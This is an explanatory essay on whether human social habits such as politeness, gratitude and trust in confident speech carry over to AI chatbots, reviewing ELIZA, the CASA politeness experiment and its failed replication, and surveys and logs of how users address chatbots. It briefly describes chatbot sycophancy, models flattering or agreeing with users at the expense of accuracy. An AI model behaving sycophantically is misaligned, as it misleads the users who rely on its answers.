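# Do human social habits carry over to AI language models?

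## Social habits and language models: what a reader needs to know

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on language models. People talk to them in ordinary language and bring habits from talking to each other. They say please and thank you and believe answers that sound confident, and some flatter or press the chatbot when it refuses a request.

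Part of this is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, such as feelings, intentions or personality, to something that is not human. But people can follow a social habit without holding such beliefs. For example, someone may thank a chatbot as they would thank a shop assistant, without believing that it has feelings.

### Why social rules work among people

A social heuristic is a quick rule learned from dealing with people, such as "return a favour" or "believe someone who sounds sure". Such rules save work. For example, most people judge a colleague's advice by listening for hesitation rather than checking every step of the reasoning. Hesitation is a social cue, which is a feature of wording, tone or presentation that, among people, signals something about the speaker, such as status, mood, closeness or intent.

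How well a quick rule works depends on where someone uses it. When people have heard of only one of two cities and guess that it is the bigger one, they are often right, because newspapers write more about big cities. The same rule is less reliable for choosing the better shampoo, because a company can buy recognition through advertising.

The rule about sounding sure works in a similar way. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, had 56 students work in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each student held a police-style composite picture that their partner could not see. On the key trials, one composite closely resembled one of the faces and the other did not closely resemble any of them. The partners could talk for up to two minutes before choosing. Each student got 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong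 face, and nothing if they disagreed.

The better-informed student's choice prevailed on 61% of trials, and the other student's on 32%. In a pilot study, people who saw only the poor composites, without talking to anyone, picked the right face 7% of the time. Students with the same composites picked it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, so deferring to the surer partner improved their accuracy. The pairs also described their pictures to each other, so they had more than tone to go on. A later experiment with simple shapes found a similar effect whether pairs met face to face or typed messages, which suggests that wording alone can convey the cue.

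Relying on a speaker's confidence makes sense if speakers sound about as sure as their knowledge warrants and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues use the used-car dealer as an example of the second condition failing. The dealer may well know more about the car, but the buyer has good reason to discount a confident promise that it will last five more years. Listeners may not always separate a speaker's certainty from their honesty. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, found that people judge both qualities from a common pattern in the voice.

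People can't directly see why someone does them a favour. Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, repeated two older experiments and confirmed that people feel more grateful to a helper who meant well than to one with a selfish motive. How indebted they felt hardly changed with the motive. I tentatively suggest that this second result matters for machines, because people who feel indebted without evidence of goodwill could also feel indebted to something that has none.

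### ELIZA

The classic example of people applying social habits to a machine involves ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and never intended to invent the chatbot.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained in full how the program works. It scans the user's sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence into parts using a template attached to that keyword, and uses a second rule to put some of the parts into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", discards "It seems that", and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would process any other word in place of "hate" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or returns to something the user typed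 earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients largely by repeating their own words back to them. He chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Much of the patient's sense of being understood comes from that assumption.

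Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. He was sure she knew it was a machine, and he later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading understanding into a program's output is now called the "ELIZA effect".

The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is rather thin evidence. David M. Berry traces Weizenbaum's accounts of it in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), but could not establish who she was. He also found that the famous printed dialogue, which later writers often attribute to her, exists in several versions and was tidied up before publication. She might also have wanted privacy from her boss while typing about her life, as she would while writing a diary, without thinking that the program understood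 her. The story does show that someone can know how a program works and still confide in it. In the 1990s, researchers built a broader theory on that possibility, called "Computers Are Social Actors".

### How a language model comes to sound like someone

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's replies as templates, but nobody writes ChatGPT's replies that way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) contrasts ELIZA, which matched simple patterns, with ChatGPT, which uses elaborate models of text and of user preferences to produce replies that sound natural and meet the user's needs.

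van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the usual course of training. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a great mass of text. Developers collect web pages, books and computer code, often trillions of words and word fragments. The model guesses the next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that the fragment that really came next becomes more likely. A great deal of this text is people addressing people, so thanks, apologies and boasts are all in there to be learned. The result can continue a text but is not yet much use for answering questions.

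Post-training is further training that makes the model helpful and teaches it to follow rules. Developers show it examples of instructions with good responses, which can also set its manner. Van Duijn and colleagues mention customer-service bots whose owners want them to be formal and empathetic, or witty and casual. The next step is preference tuning. In a common version, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers they like, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

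Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The compliance rate is the share of such requests that a model fulfils. Another product of training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

The last ingredient is the system prompt, a text that the company running the chatbot usually places before the user's first message. Most users never see it. It may give the chatbot a name, a job and a tone, so a single line such as "be cheerful and encouraging" can change the chatbot's manner in every conversation that follows.

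A chatbot's friendliness has different origins from a person's. Some of it is deliberate. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes the AI company Anthropic on a stage of training, introduced with Claude 3 in 2024, that aims at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Some of it seems to arise without specific training. In its post on the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to respond warmly, but that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default anyway. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, trace this to pretraining, where a model learns to simulate many characters.

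Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system can produce caring text purely by prediction. They distinguish perceived empathy, which is how caring a reply seems to the reader, from whether the model feels anything. Readers often rate a model's replies as more empathetic than replies written by people. But they also tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever the content, which is a reason to be careful with those ratings.

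A model's social cues may carry some information. People who write down what they know tend to sound surer than people who are guessing, and a model trained on their writing may learn some of that link between sounding sure and knowing. Training on what readers like may also weaken the link, so how much of it remains needs to be measured for each model. Human cues aren't perfectly reliable either, since many shop assistants are cheerful because their job requires it.

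### Three separate questions

"Do social habits carry over to language models?" runs together at least three questions:

1. Do people carry the habit over, treating the model as they would treat a person?
2. Does the model respond as a person would?
3. Does the habit lead the user to a correct judgement?

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a certain cheap railway ticket is refundable, and the chatbot says it is. The traveller thanks it, and the chatbot replies that it was a pleasure and wishes them a good journey. After this exchange, the traveller is a little more convinced that the ticket is refundable.

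The traveller has carried a habit over. The chatbot's reply looks like what a polite clerk would say, but it comes about differently. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) points out that a model handles a "thank you" as one more prompt. In the paper's tests, the model processed the whole conversation again and generated a new reply. Over 10,000 such exchanges with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, this took an average of 0.245 watt-hours per exchange, about what a 5-watt bulb uses in three minutes.

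But thanking the chatbot doesn't help the traveller judge its answer about the refund. The answer was already right or wrong, and the gracious reply added no information about railway rules. A human clerk's reply might have helped a little, because a clerk who had been guessing might feel awkward at being thanked and say "do check at the desk, though". A chatbot could write that too, but the absence of such a warning is only weak evidence that its answer was right.

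Flattery might influence a model even if few users think of trying it. A user might trust a confident tone out of habit and be right, because in that model a confident tone happens to go with accuracy on that kind of question. An experiment that answers one of the three questions can leave the other two unanswered.

### Reading the results

To find out whether a cue has an effect, researchers compare what happens with and without it. They usually divide people at random into groups, give one group the cue, and keep another as a control group without it. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the cue. Chan and colleagues' study of favours included 759 American students in total. In one part, the researchers randomly varied whether the helper in a story was kind, selfish or had no stated motive, with the last version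 as the control. Experiments on models work in much the same way. Researchers give the model the same request twice, once with the cue and once without.

Many results are percentages, which can be compared in two ways. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in percentage points. In the experiment with the suspects' faces, 61% against 32% is a gap of 29 percentage points. One could also say that the better-informed partner prevailed 91% more often. That is also correct, but it sounds far more dramatic, and the figure would still be 91% if the two percentages were 0.61% and 0.32%.

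For ratings and other scores, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

People usually call a d of 0.2 small and a d of 0.8 large. Chan and colleagues found that the helper's motive changed people's inclination to return the favour by a d of 0.66, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 0.84. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So the groups overlap a lot even when d is fairly large.

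What the researchers measured also matters. Students in the favour study only reported how inclined they would be to reciprocate in an imagined situation. Pulford and colleagues had students rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and also make choices that cost or earned them money. The average ratings of well-informed and poorly informed students were only about 12 points apart (70 against 57), probably because talking to their partners had already made the poorly informed students more confident. The choices showed much more clearly who had persuaded whom.

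The same gap appears in research on trust. Self-reported trust is how much people say they trust something, for instance by ticking a number on a scale. Behavioural trust is the trust they show through what they do or risk, such as staking money on a chatbot's answer. Someone can call a chatbot unreliable and still follow its advice.

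## Are people polite to computers? The 1994 experiment and its replication

In the best-known experiment on social habits and machines, the participants insisted that they would never be polite to a computer, but their ratings suggested that they had been.

### How the experiment worked

Ed Koch, a mayor of New York, liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Reeves and Nass use his question in *The Media Equation* (1996) to explain a rule of politeness. Most people would tell the mayor to his face that he was doing well. If a pollster phoned that evening with the same question, they would be franker, and their answers would vary more.

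Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues tested whether the rule also holds when a computer asks about itself. They published the experiment in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney gave a fuller account in 1999 in *Are people polite to computers?*

Heyselaar (2023) worked from the original scripts and describes the session in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Participants sat one at a time at a desktop computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer showed them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and they indicated how much they already knew about each. Everyone got the same facts in the same order, but participants believed that their answers affected which facts they would get, which made the session feel like an exchange.

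A 12-question test followed. The program told everyone that they had got the same eight questions right. As it went through the answers, it also praised its own teaching, with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well". This made the polite answer clear before anyone was asked about the computer's performance.

Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Ten people did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper.

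On an index combining all the ratings, people who answered on the computer that had taught them gave an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for people who answered on the other computer. People who answered on paper also gave lower ratings. Answers given on the teaching computer also varied less, as polite answers tend to. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same outcome.

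Nass and his colleagues interpreted this as politeness because the facts, the test and the self-praise were the same for everyone, and only the place where people gave their ratings differed. According to Reeves and Nass, nobody guessed that the study was about politeness, and when the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having acted that way.

### What the theory claims

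The theory that grew out of this work, "Computers Are Social Actors" or CASA, holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. Reeves and Nass argue that this has an evolutionary cause. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people developed quick social responses and never needed a way to switch them off. A computer that uses words and takes turns can set off the same responses.

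Reeves and Nass extended this to television and other media with the "media equation", the idea that people respond to media as they respond to real people and places. They wrote, "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." By 1996 they counted 35 studies in support. Their method was to take a finding about how people treat each other, replace "person" with "computer", and run the experiment again.

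If the response is automatic, experience with computers should not weaken it. The researchers chose participants who used computers every day, and many wrote programs. These people were among the least likely to think that a computer has feelings.

Reeves and Nass distinguish CASA from anthropomorphism, which they consider rare. Heyselaar describes anthropomorphism as a conscious belief and CASA as an unconscious reaction.

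*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists two conditions from Nass's own writings for the theory to apply. The machine must present enough social cues, and people must see it as a source of messages rather than a channel for them, like a telephone. A stapler with googly eyes glued on, for example, wouldn't qualify. But nobody has defined how many cues are "enough", so a defender of the theory can always blame a failed experiment on too few of them. It is hard to explain a failure of the politeness experiment this way, because Reeves and Nass emphasized that plain text on a black-and-white screen was enough to produce the effect.

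### Were people being polite to the programmer?

Participants might have been sparing the programmer's feelings. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking of the programmer, but this is weak evidence because they also argue that people can't report why they respond socially to machines. Their better reply is that people who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, so courtesy towards that person should have raised the ratings on both machines equally.

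Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people always treat a computer as a stand-in for its programmer. Everyone had an identical session, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers. What participants were told made a difference, which it should not have done if they were treating the computer as the programmer anyway. It also made a difference in a second version that replaced the programmer with an imagined person on the network.

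So people can respond to a computer as something separate from its makers. But the same result is a slight problem for CASA, because a sentence of instruction was enough to change how people responded. Their beliefs about who or what they were dealing with evidently mattered, even if the response was otherwise automatic.

### The 2022 replication

Nobody repeated the politeness experiment with the original procedure for almost three decades, until Heyselaar did so in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Her 132 participants had an average age of just under 23. She kept the script, including the rule that the computer must never call itself "I", and dropped only the paper questionnaire.

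| | Original experiment | Heyselaar's replication |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Cohen's d | about 1.6 | −0.03 |

The d of 1.6 follows from the test statistic that Heyselaar quotes for the original experiment, and is about twice the size usually considered large. In the replication, the effect was practically zero, and the difference in spread also disappeared.

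### Why ten people per group is too few

Averages from small groups jump around. If one group of ten happens to include two or three generous raters, its average rises for reasons that have nothing to do with the computer. With n people in each group, the typical size of this random error, measured in the same units as d, is roughly:

error in d ≈ √(2 / n)

With ten people per group, this comes to about 0.45. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For groups of this size, the observed difference must be about 2.1 times the random error, so d must be at least 0.94.

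A true effect of exactly 0.94 would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance would put the observed effect below 0.94 as often as above it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which here requires a true d of about 1.3. For comparison, the helper's motive in Chan and colleagues' favour study had an effect of 0.66. If politeness to computers were a medium-sized effect of 0.5, an experiment with ten people per group would detect it less than one time in five.

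Statistically significant results from small groups also tend to overstate the effect. If the true effect is 0.5, an experiment of this size reaches significance only when the measured effect is at least 0.94, nearly double the true one. Heyselaar planned for 64 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. Her result is compatible with true effects from roughly −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original figure but not a small one. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people per group.

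If the choice of computer made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the original experiment would still appear by chance about three times in a thousand. That figure assumes that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance and would also have published a null result. The repetitions with paper and with voices make luck a less plausible explanation. Reeves and Nass also describe a version with 22 people, in which ratings on the same computer were higher for 20 of 22 adjectives, though this version may overlap with the experiments in the journal article. All of this evidence comes from one research group and one procedure, so a flaw in the procedure would affect all of it.

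Attempts with other devices have had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1999 paper. It records that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch's 2020 experiment with robots, as failed.

### Has the novelty worn off?

Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. The Stanford students knew computers well, but mostly as tools for e-mail and word processing. A computer that taught them and commented on its own work was new to them. She points to research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people who chatted with the same chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable each time.

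She also argues that experiments tend to find social responses to new devices but not to familiar ones. This is less convincing, because it is easy to sort devices into new and familiar once the results are known. She counts a lost robot asking for help in 2016 as new and robots in 2021 as familiar, although few people had a robot at home in either year.

Evidence on age better supports the idea. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, reports no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Many people in that age group were teenagers or students in the mid-1990s, much like Nass's participants. If the finding holds up, the original result was probably not due to chance alone.

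The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity, but the older group has also had decades to get used to computers. Perhaps the difference depends on what people learned to expect from computers when they were young. A result in such a narrow age band could also be an accident of how the researchers divided the sample, so the study needs repeating.

Two studies of other technologies had similar results. In *Being a nice partner*, older adults rated a conversational agent as more pleasant when the agent asked for the rating than when a human experimenter did, while younger adults gave similar ratings either way. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes an Imperial College London experiment in which people played a ball-tossing game with a virtual agent. Participants tried to include the agent when it seemed left out, and this tendency was stronger among older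 participants.

Gambino and colleagues suggest instead that people may still act without thinking, but from habits they have formed specifically for machines. Someone who has rated hundreds of apps may rate a computer tutor as one more app. Novelty and machine-specific habits both predict equal ratings on the two computers, so Heyselaar's experiment can't distinguish them. Unlike the habit explanation, though, the novelty explanation predicts that each new kind of device should bring the effect back for a while.

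### Did people assume that the computers were connected?

Heyselaar raises another possible explanation that is consistent with the theory. People now expect computers to share data, so participants might have assumed that the first computer would have access to ratings typed into the second, and been polite on both.

The ratings fit this surprisingly well. Both groups in 2022 gave 5.7, close to the 5.6 of the supposedly polite group in the original, and the spread of their ratings was also nearer to that group's. But students in another country, three decades later, might just have liked the tutor a little more. A paper questionnaire would have helped to show which explanation was right. Few people expect a computer to read what they write on paper, so if politeness had raised the ratings on both computers, ratings on paper should have been lower. Heyselaar left this condition out because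 paper differs from a screen in other ways too.

Differences in equipment and participants seem less likely to explain the failed replication. The original study used a black NeXT computer and the new one used a Dell, and Dutch students may care less about American dating statistics than Stanford students did. The second computer may also have stood in a different place, since Reeves and Nass put it across the room and Heyselaar put it next door. But explaining the failure by these differences means giving up the strongest version of CASA, because a response common to "all people" should appear despite them.

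### What this means for chatbots

Heyselaar suggests that today's chatbots and robots may also stop seeming like social actors within a generation. Her experiment can't establish that because it removed nearly every social cue, whereas a chatbot says "I", answers what the user has just written, and may have a name and a voice. People could have stopped being polite to a plain desktop computer and still be polite to ChatGPT. The failed replication does mean that researchers can't assume people are polite to computers. Van Duijn and colleagues still use CASA as a "theoretical anchor" for work on language models, even though its classic experiment didn't replicate.

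No published study seems to have repeated the original test with a language model by having it teach people, then comparing the ratings they give when the model itself asks with those they give elsewhere. In a similar study described by Rotterdam School of Management (2024), Tsekouras, Gutt and Heimbach had people review a short film or a university course, either through a chatbot or on an ordinary form. People gave higher ratings through the chatbot, and higher still when it was very humanlike, but their reviews were shorter and less helpful. The chatbot asked about a film or a course rather than itself, so people had no obvious reason to spare its feelings. The researchers attribute part of the increase to people enjoying the conversation.

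Other work suggests that whether people believe they are talking to a human matters more than CASA implies. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from people, but only when the researchers labelled them as human.

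A proper test with a chatbot would also need a definition of "the same computer". Users could rate the chatbot in the same conversation, in a new conversation with the same model, or through another company's chatbot. In the new conversation, the model might have no record of the lesson. If users were kinder only in the original conversation, they would be treating that conversation, rather than the model or the company, as the one whose feelings they should spare. Comparing these ratings with ones given on a paper questionnaire would show whether users were being polite in all three cases.

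## How people speak to chatbots in practice

Most people who use AI say in surveys that they are polite to it, but researchers who study real conversations find that users rarely write "please" or "thank you".

### What people tell surveys

The publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK in December 2024. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of the American AI users and 71% of the British ones said they were always polite to AI. Only about half of the respondents used AI, so each percentage is based on roughly 250 people and could be off by about six points through chance alone. TechRadar also reports that politeness had risen within three months, by 11 points in the UK and by 3 in the US, though the American rise is too small to mean much.

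Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* covers the same survey but puts the polite share at 55%. The two reports are consistent if Tom's Guide used the American answers and grouped polite users by their reasons. About 55% of American users were polite because it is nice, and another 12% because they feared a robot uprising, for a total of 67%.

Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports a survey of 2,000 people about chatbots and automated services. Nearly half described themselves as polite. A quarter called themselves functional, meaning that they ask for what they want and don't usually add a "please".

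### What the conversations contain

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The random sample covered free and paid accounts but left out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A language model put each conversation into one of five classes:

| Class | How the user addresses the AI | Share |
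|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's output | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

The blunt and neutral categories overlap. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" is matter-of-fact, but it also has no polite softening. The model had to choose one label, so the 81.5% classed as blunt shouldn't be read as the share of users who were curt. It is safer to combine the two categories and say that users were neither noticeably polite nor rude in 93.1% of conversations.

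To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the Stanford researchers only summaries and totals, so they couldn't check the labels against the conversations. They had tested their instructions beforehand on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model's labels matched the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. This is a weak test because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same ten conversations. Even without that tuning, a model that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

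### Why surveys and logs disagree

Much of the gap could come from what each study counts. On Claude.ai, each conversation got a single label. If someone writes nine bare requests and then "thanks!", the model could reasonably label the conversation blunt or polite. This pattern is common. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that people usually say thanks in their last message. They also use "please" more just after the first message than in it, and much less later on. The paper suggests that people treat the opening message like a search query and only later become conversational.

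Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, counted single messages instead. They took 2,000 English messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Language models labelled the messages, and the two linguists checked every label. Politeness markers appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. If the markers were spread randomly across requests at the 2025 rate, 44% of conversations with five requests would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because some people use many markers and others none. Still, counting any conversation with even one "please" as polite would probably give a much higher figure than the 6% on Claude.ai.

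Surveys also count people rather than conversations, and blunt people may use chatbots more. But this alone can't explain the gap. If 70% of users were polite in every conversation, each of the others would need about 37 times as many conversations as a polite user to bring the polite share of conversations down to 6%.

Another apparent conflict arises because one source counts people and the other counts conversations. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which most people admitted to swearing at a chatbot. On Claude.ai, only 0.9% of conversations were rude. At that rate, a typical user would have an even chance of being rude at least once within 77 conversations.

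The studies cover different products too. Future's survey included smart speakers, and people may be more polite when they speak aloud. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 people used more polite wording with ChatGPT by voice than by text. Future's survey was also more than a year older than the Claude.ai sample, so manners may have changed in between.

Šekrst and Karlić's figures point to a decline in politeness, but ChatGPT gained a great many users between 2023 and 2025, so the decline could have happened without any individual becoming curter. People also began to write less in general. The share of task requests that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who types only "to English" leaves out the verb as well as "please", and may do so because they trust the model to understand rather than because their manners have worsened.

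These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. About nine in ten requests contain no courtesy, so some people who say they are "always" polite are probably exaggerating. People like to think of themselves as polite, and they may remember the times they said "thank you" better than the times they didn't. Researchers could measure the exaggeration by asking people about their manners and comparing the answers with chat histories they agree to share.

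### How politeness fades during a session

Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people complete a series of written tasks with an AI system. They randomly varied whether the AI appeared with no icon, a robot icon or a human face, and measured politeness from markers in people's wording. Their statistical models accounted for task order and differences between individuals.

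People became less polite as the session went on, except for a brief recovery at the start of the second task. The recovery suggests that people use courtesy partly to open an exchange. A person might ask a colleague "could you please check this page?" and then say only "and this one". People stayed polite for longer when the icon on the screen was a human face. The researchers assigned the icons at random, so the face itself is the likely cause.

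Lazebnik and colleagues also report that politeness fell faster with chatbots than it does between people. The evidence for this is weaker, because the human conversations came from an existing dataset. None of the 1,684 participants was assigned a human partner, so the two sets of conversations may also have differed in their tasks and participants.

Younger participants were less polite overall. Frequent AI users also seemed less polite, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Frequent users may have seemed less polite only because many of them were young. This is weak evidence against Heyselaar's proposal, made about desktop computers, that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar.

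### Do the same cues work with an AI?

*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compares both sides of 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT, from WildChat, with 10,784 conversations between two people, from the Topical-Chat collection.

For every message, they counted 32 politeness markers and divided the counts by the message's length. They grouped the markers into softening (such as hedges, apologies and "please"), control over the exchange, emotion, and structure (such as questions and explicit reasoning). Another program scored moral language. They then measured how closely each message resembled the one before it, from 0 to 1:

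similarity = (shared words + grammatical style + courtesy + emotional tone) / 4

The score for shared words is the number of distinct words that appear in both messages divided by the number of distinct words across the two. For example, if one person asks "Do you like superhero movies?" and the other replies "Yes, I do like superhero movies. Do you like Marvel?", the messages share five of eight distinct words, for a score of 0.63. People who get on well tend to adapt to each other's language, so researchers often treat this kind of similarity as a sign of cooperation.

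Mitiaeva and Xiao tested which features of a message predicted similarity in the next turn. A plus sign means that more of the feature went with more similarity:

| Feature of the message | Written by a person to a person | Written by ChatGPT to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Softening | +0.303 | −0.470 |
| Language about purity and degradation | −0.113 | +0.160 |
| Giving the other side room to shape the exchange | +0.204 | +0.416 |
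| Structure | −0.131 | −0.473 |

Hedges and apologies were associated with more similarity afterwards in conversations between people, but with less when they came from ChatGPT. The association also reversed for purity language. Giving the other side room was associated with more similarity in both settings.

However, the effects are very small. If one word in 20 were a softener and the similarity score would otherwise be 0.40, the softener would be associated with a score of about 0.404 between people and 0.394 after a ChatGPT message. With more than 200,000 ChatGPT messages, even differences this small can be statistically significant.

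The measurements may also explain part of the reversal. Hedges, apologies, thanks and "please" count towards both softening and the courtesy part of similarity. When ChatGPT apologises and the user answers tersely, as most users do, the courtesy score drops automatically. ChatGPT also tends to apologise when it makes a mistake or refuses a request, and a user who then changes course will use different words.

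The biggest weakness is how different the two collections are. In Topical-Chat, two equals chat about subjects they have both been given reading material on. In WildChat, users mostly want something done, and ChatGPT writes about twice as many words as they do. Mitiaeva and Xiao reduced the problem by first comparing the two speakers within each collection. They also checked that changes of topic and message length didn't alter the direction of the results. But these checks can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of asking for help, because the two occur together in the data. Conversations in which people ask human experts for help would make a better comparison. The AI conversations also all involved older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini.

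A comparison within WildChat is less open to this objection. ChatGPT used more emotional language than its users did, while users softened their wording slightly more than ChatGPT did. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined users' chat histories and found that humanlike language had become more common in ChatGPT's replies, especially after mid-2024, without a matching change in what users wrote. If people automatically returned a chatbot's warmth, their messages should have become warmer too.

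### Why people bother, and what it costs

In Future's survey, over 80% of polite users in both countries said they were polite because it is nice or the right thing to do. Nearly all the rest mentioned a robot uprising. Tom's Guide took that answer as a joke, but some may have meant it, since 39% of the Americans in Talker Research's survey thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes courtesy as a way of respecting oneself. Some users are also polite because they hope for better answers.

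Most people who were impolite to chatbots said they wanted to keep their requests short. In the US, two-fifths of impolite users saw no point in being polite to a machine.

Delavande and colleagues measured an average of 0.245 watt-hours for saying "thank you" to a chatbot, mostly from writing the reply. On their equipment, producing one word fragment took about 35 times as much energy as reading one. Adding "please" to a question that gets a 200-fragment answer uses roughly 0.0001 watt-hours, less than a thousandth of the energy of a separate "thank you", provided that the answer doesn't get longer.

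That proviso matters because tone can change the answer. Elsweiler (2026) found that impolite requests produced up to 48% fewer pieces of information per watt-hour than polite ones. Delavande and colleagues' figure is only a rough guide to commercial chatbots, because they ran a small model on one request at a time. Companies run larger models, which use more energy, but they can save some energy by processing many requests together.

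Šekrst and Karlić recount that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said users' courtesy costs tens of millions of dollars and called it money well spent. In RNZ's *Do we need to be saying 'please' and 'thanks' to AI?*, one expert, Jurkiewicz, estimates that extra-polite Americans could use as much energy as a nuclear reactor produces. At 0.245 watt-hours per thank-you, a one-gigawatt reactor could power 98 billion a day, or nearly 300 for every American. This calculation supports another expert in the article, Lensen, who calls such claims overblown.

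### Does curtness spread to dealings with people?

Turkle also worries that people who are rude to machines will get used to it and be rude to each other too. Gu, Chen and colleagues call this "norm leakage" in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They describe it as the reverse of CASA, since habits from talking to machines would pass into conversations between people. They suspect that sycophantic chatbots make it worse by rewarding even curt or selfish messages with a friendly answer.

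Some direct evidence comes from an experiment by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the researchers told some people that it was an AI and others that it was a human called Alex. People who thought they were talking to an AI wrote more demandingly and less warmly. Afterwards, they also judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, with a Cohen's d of 0.24. This is a small effect. A random person from the AI group would be harsher than one from the other group about 57% of the time.

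Because only the label differed, the experiment shows that believing a partner is an AI can affect how people treat the next person. It doesn't show that curtness caused the harsher judgements, because that belief might make people colder or more critical, which would affect both their wording and their judgements. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell everyone they were talking to an AI and randomly ask half of them to be polite.

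Gu and colleagues also cite studies of other behaviour. For instance, people who had dealt with an unfair AI were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer. Such results make some kind of spillover more plausible, but they are about how the AI treated people, not how people spoke to it.

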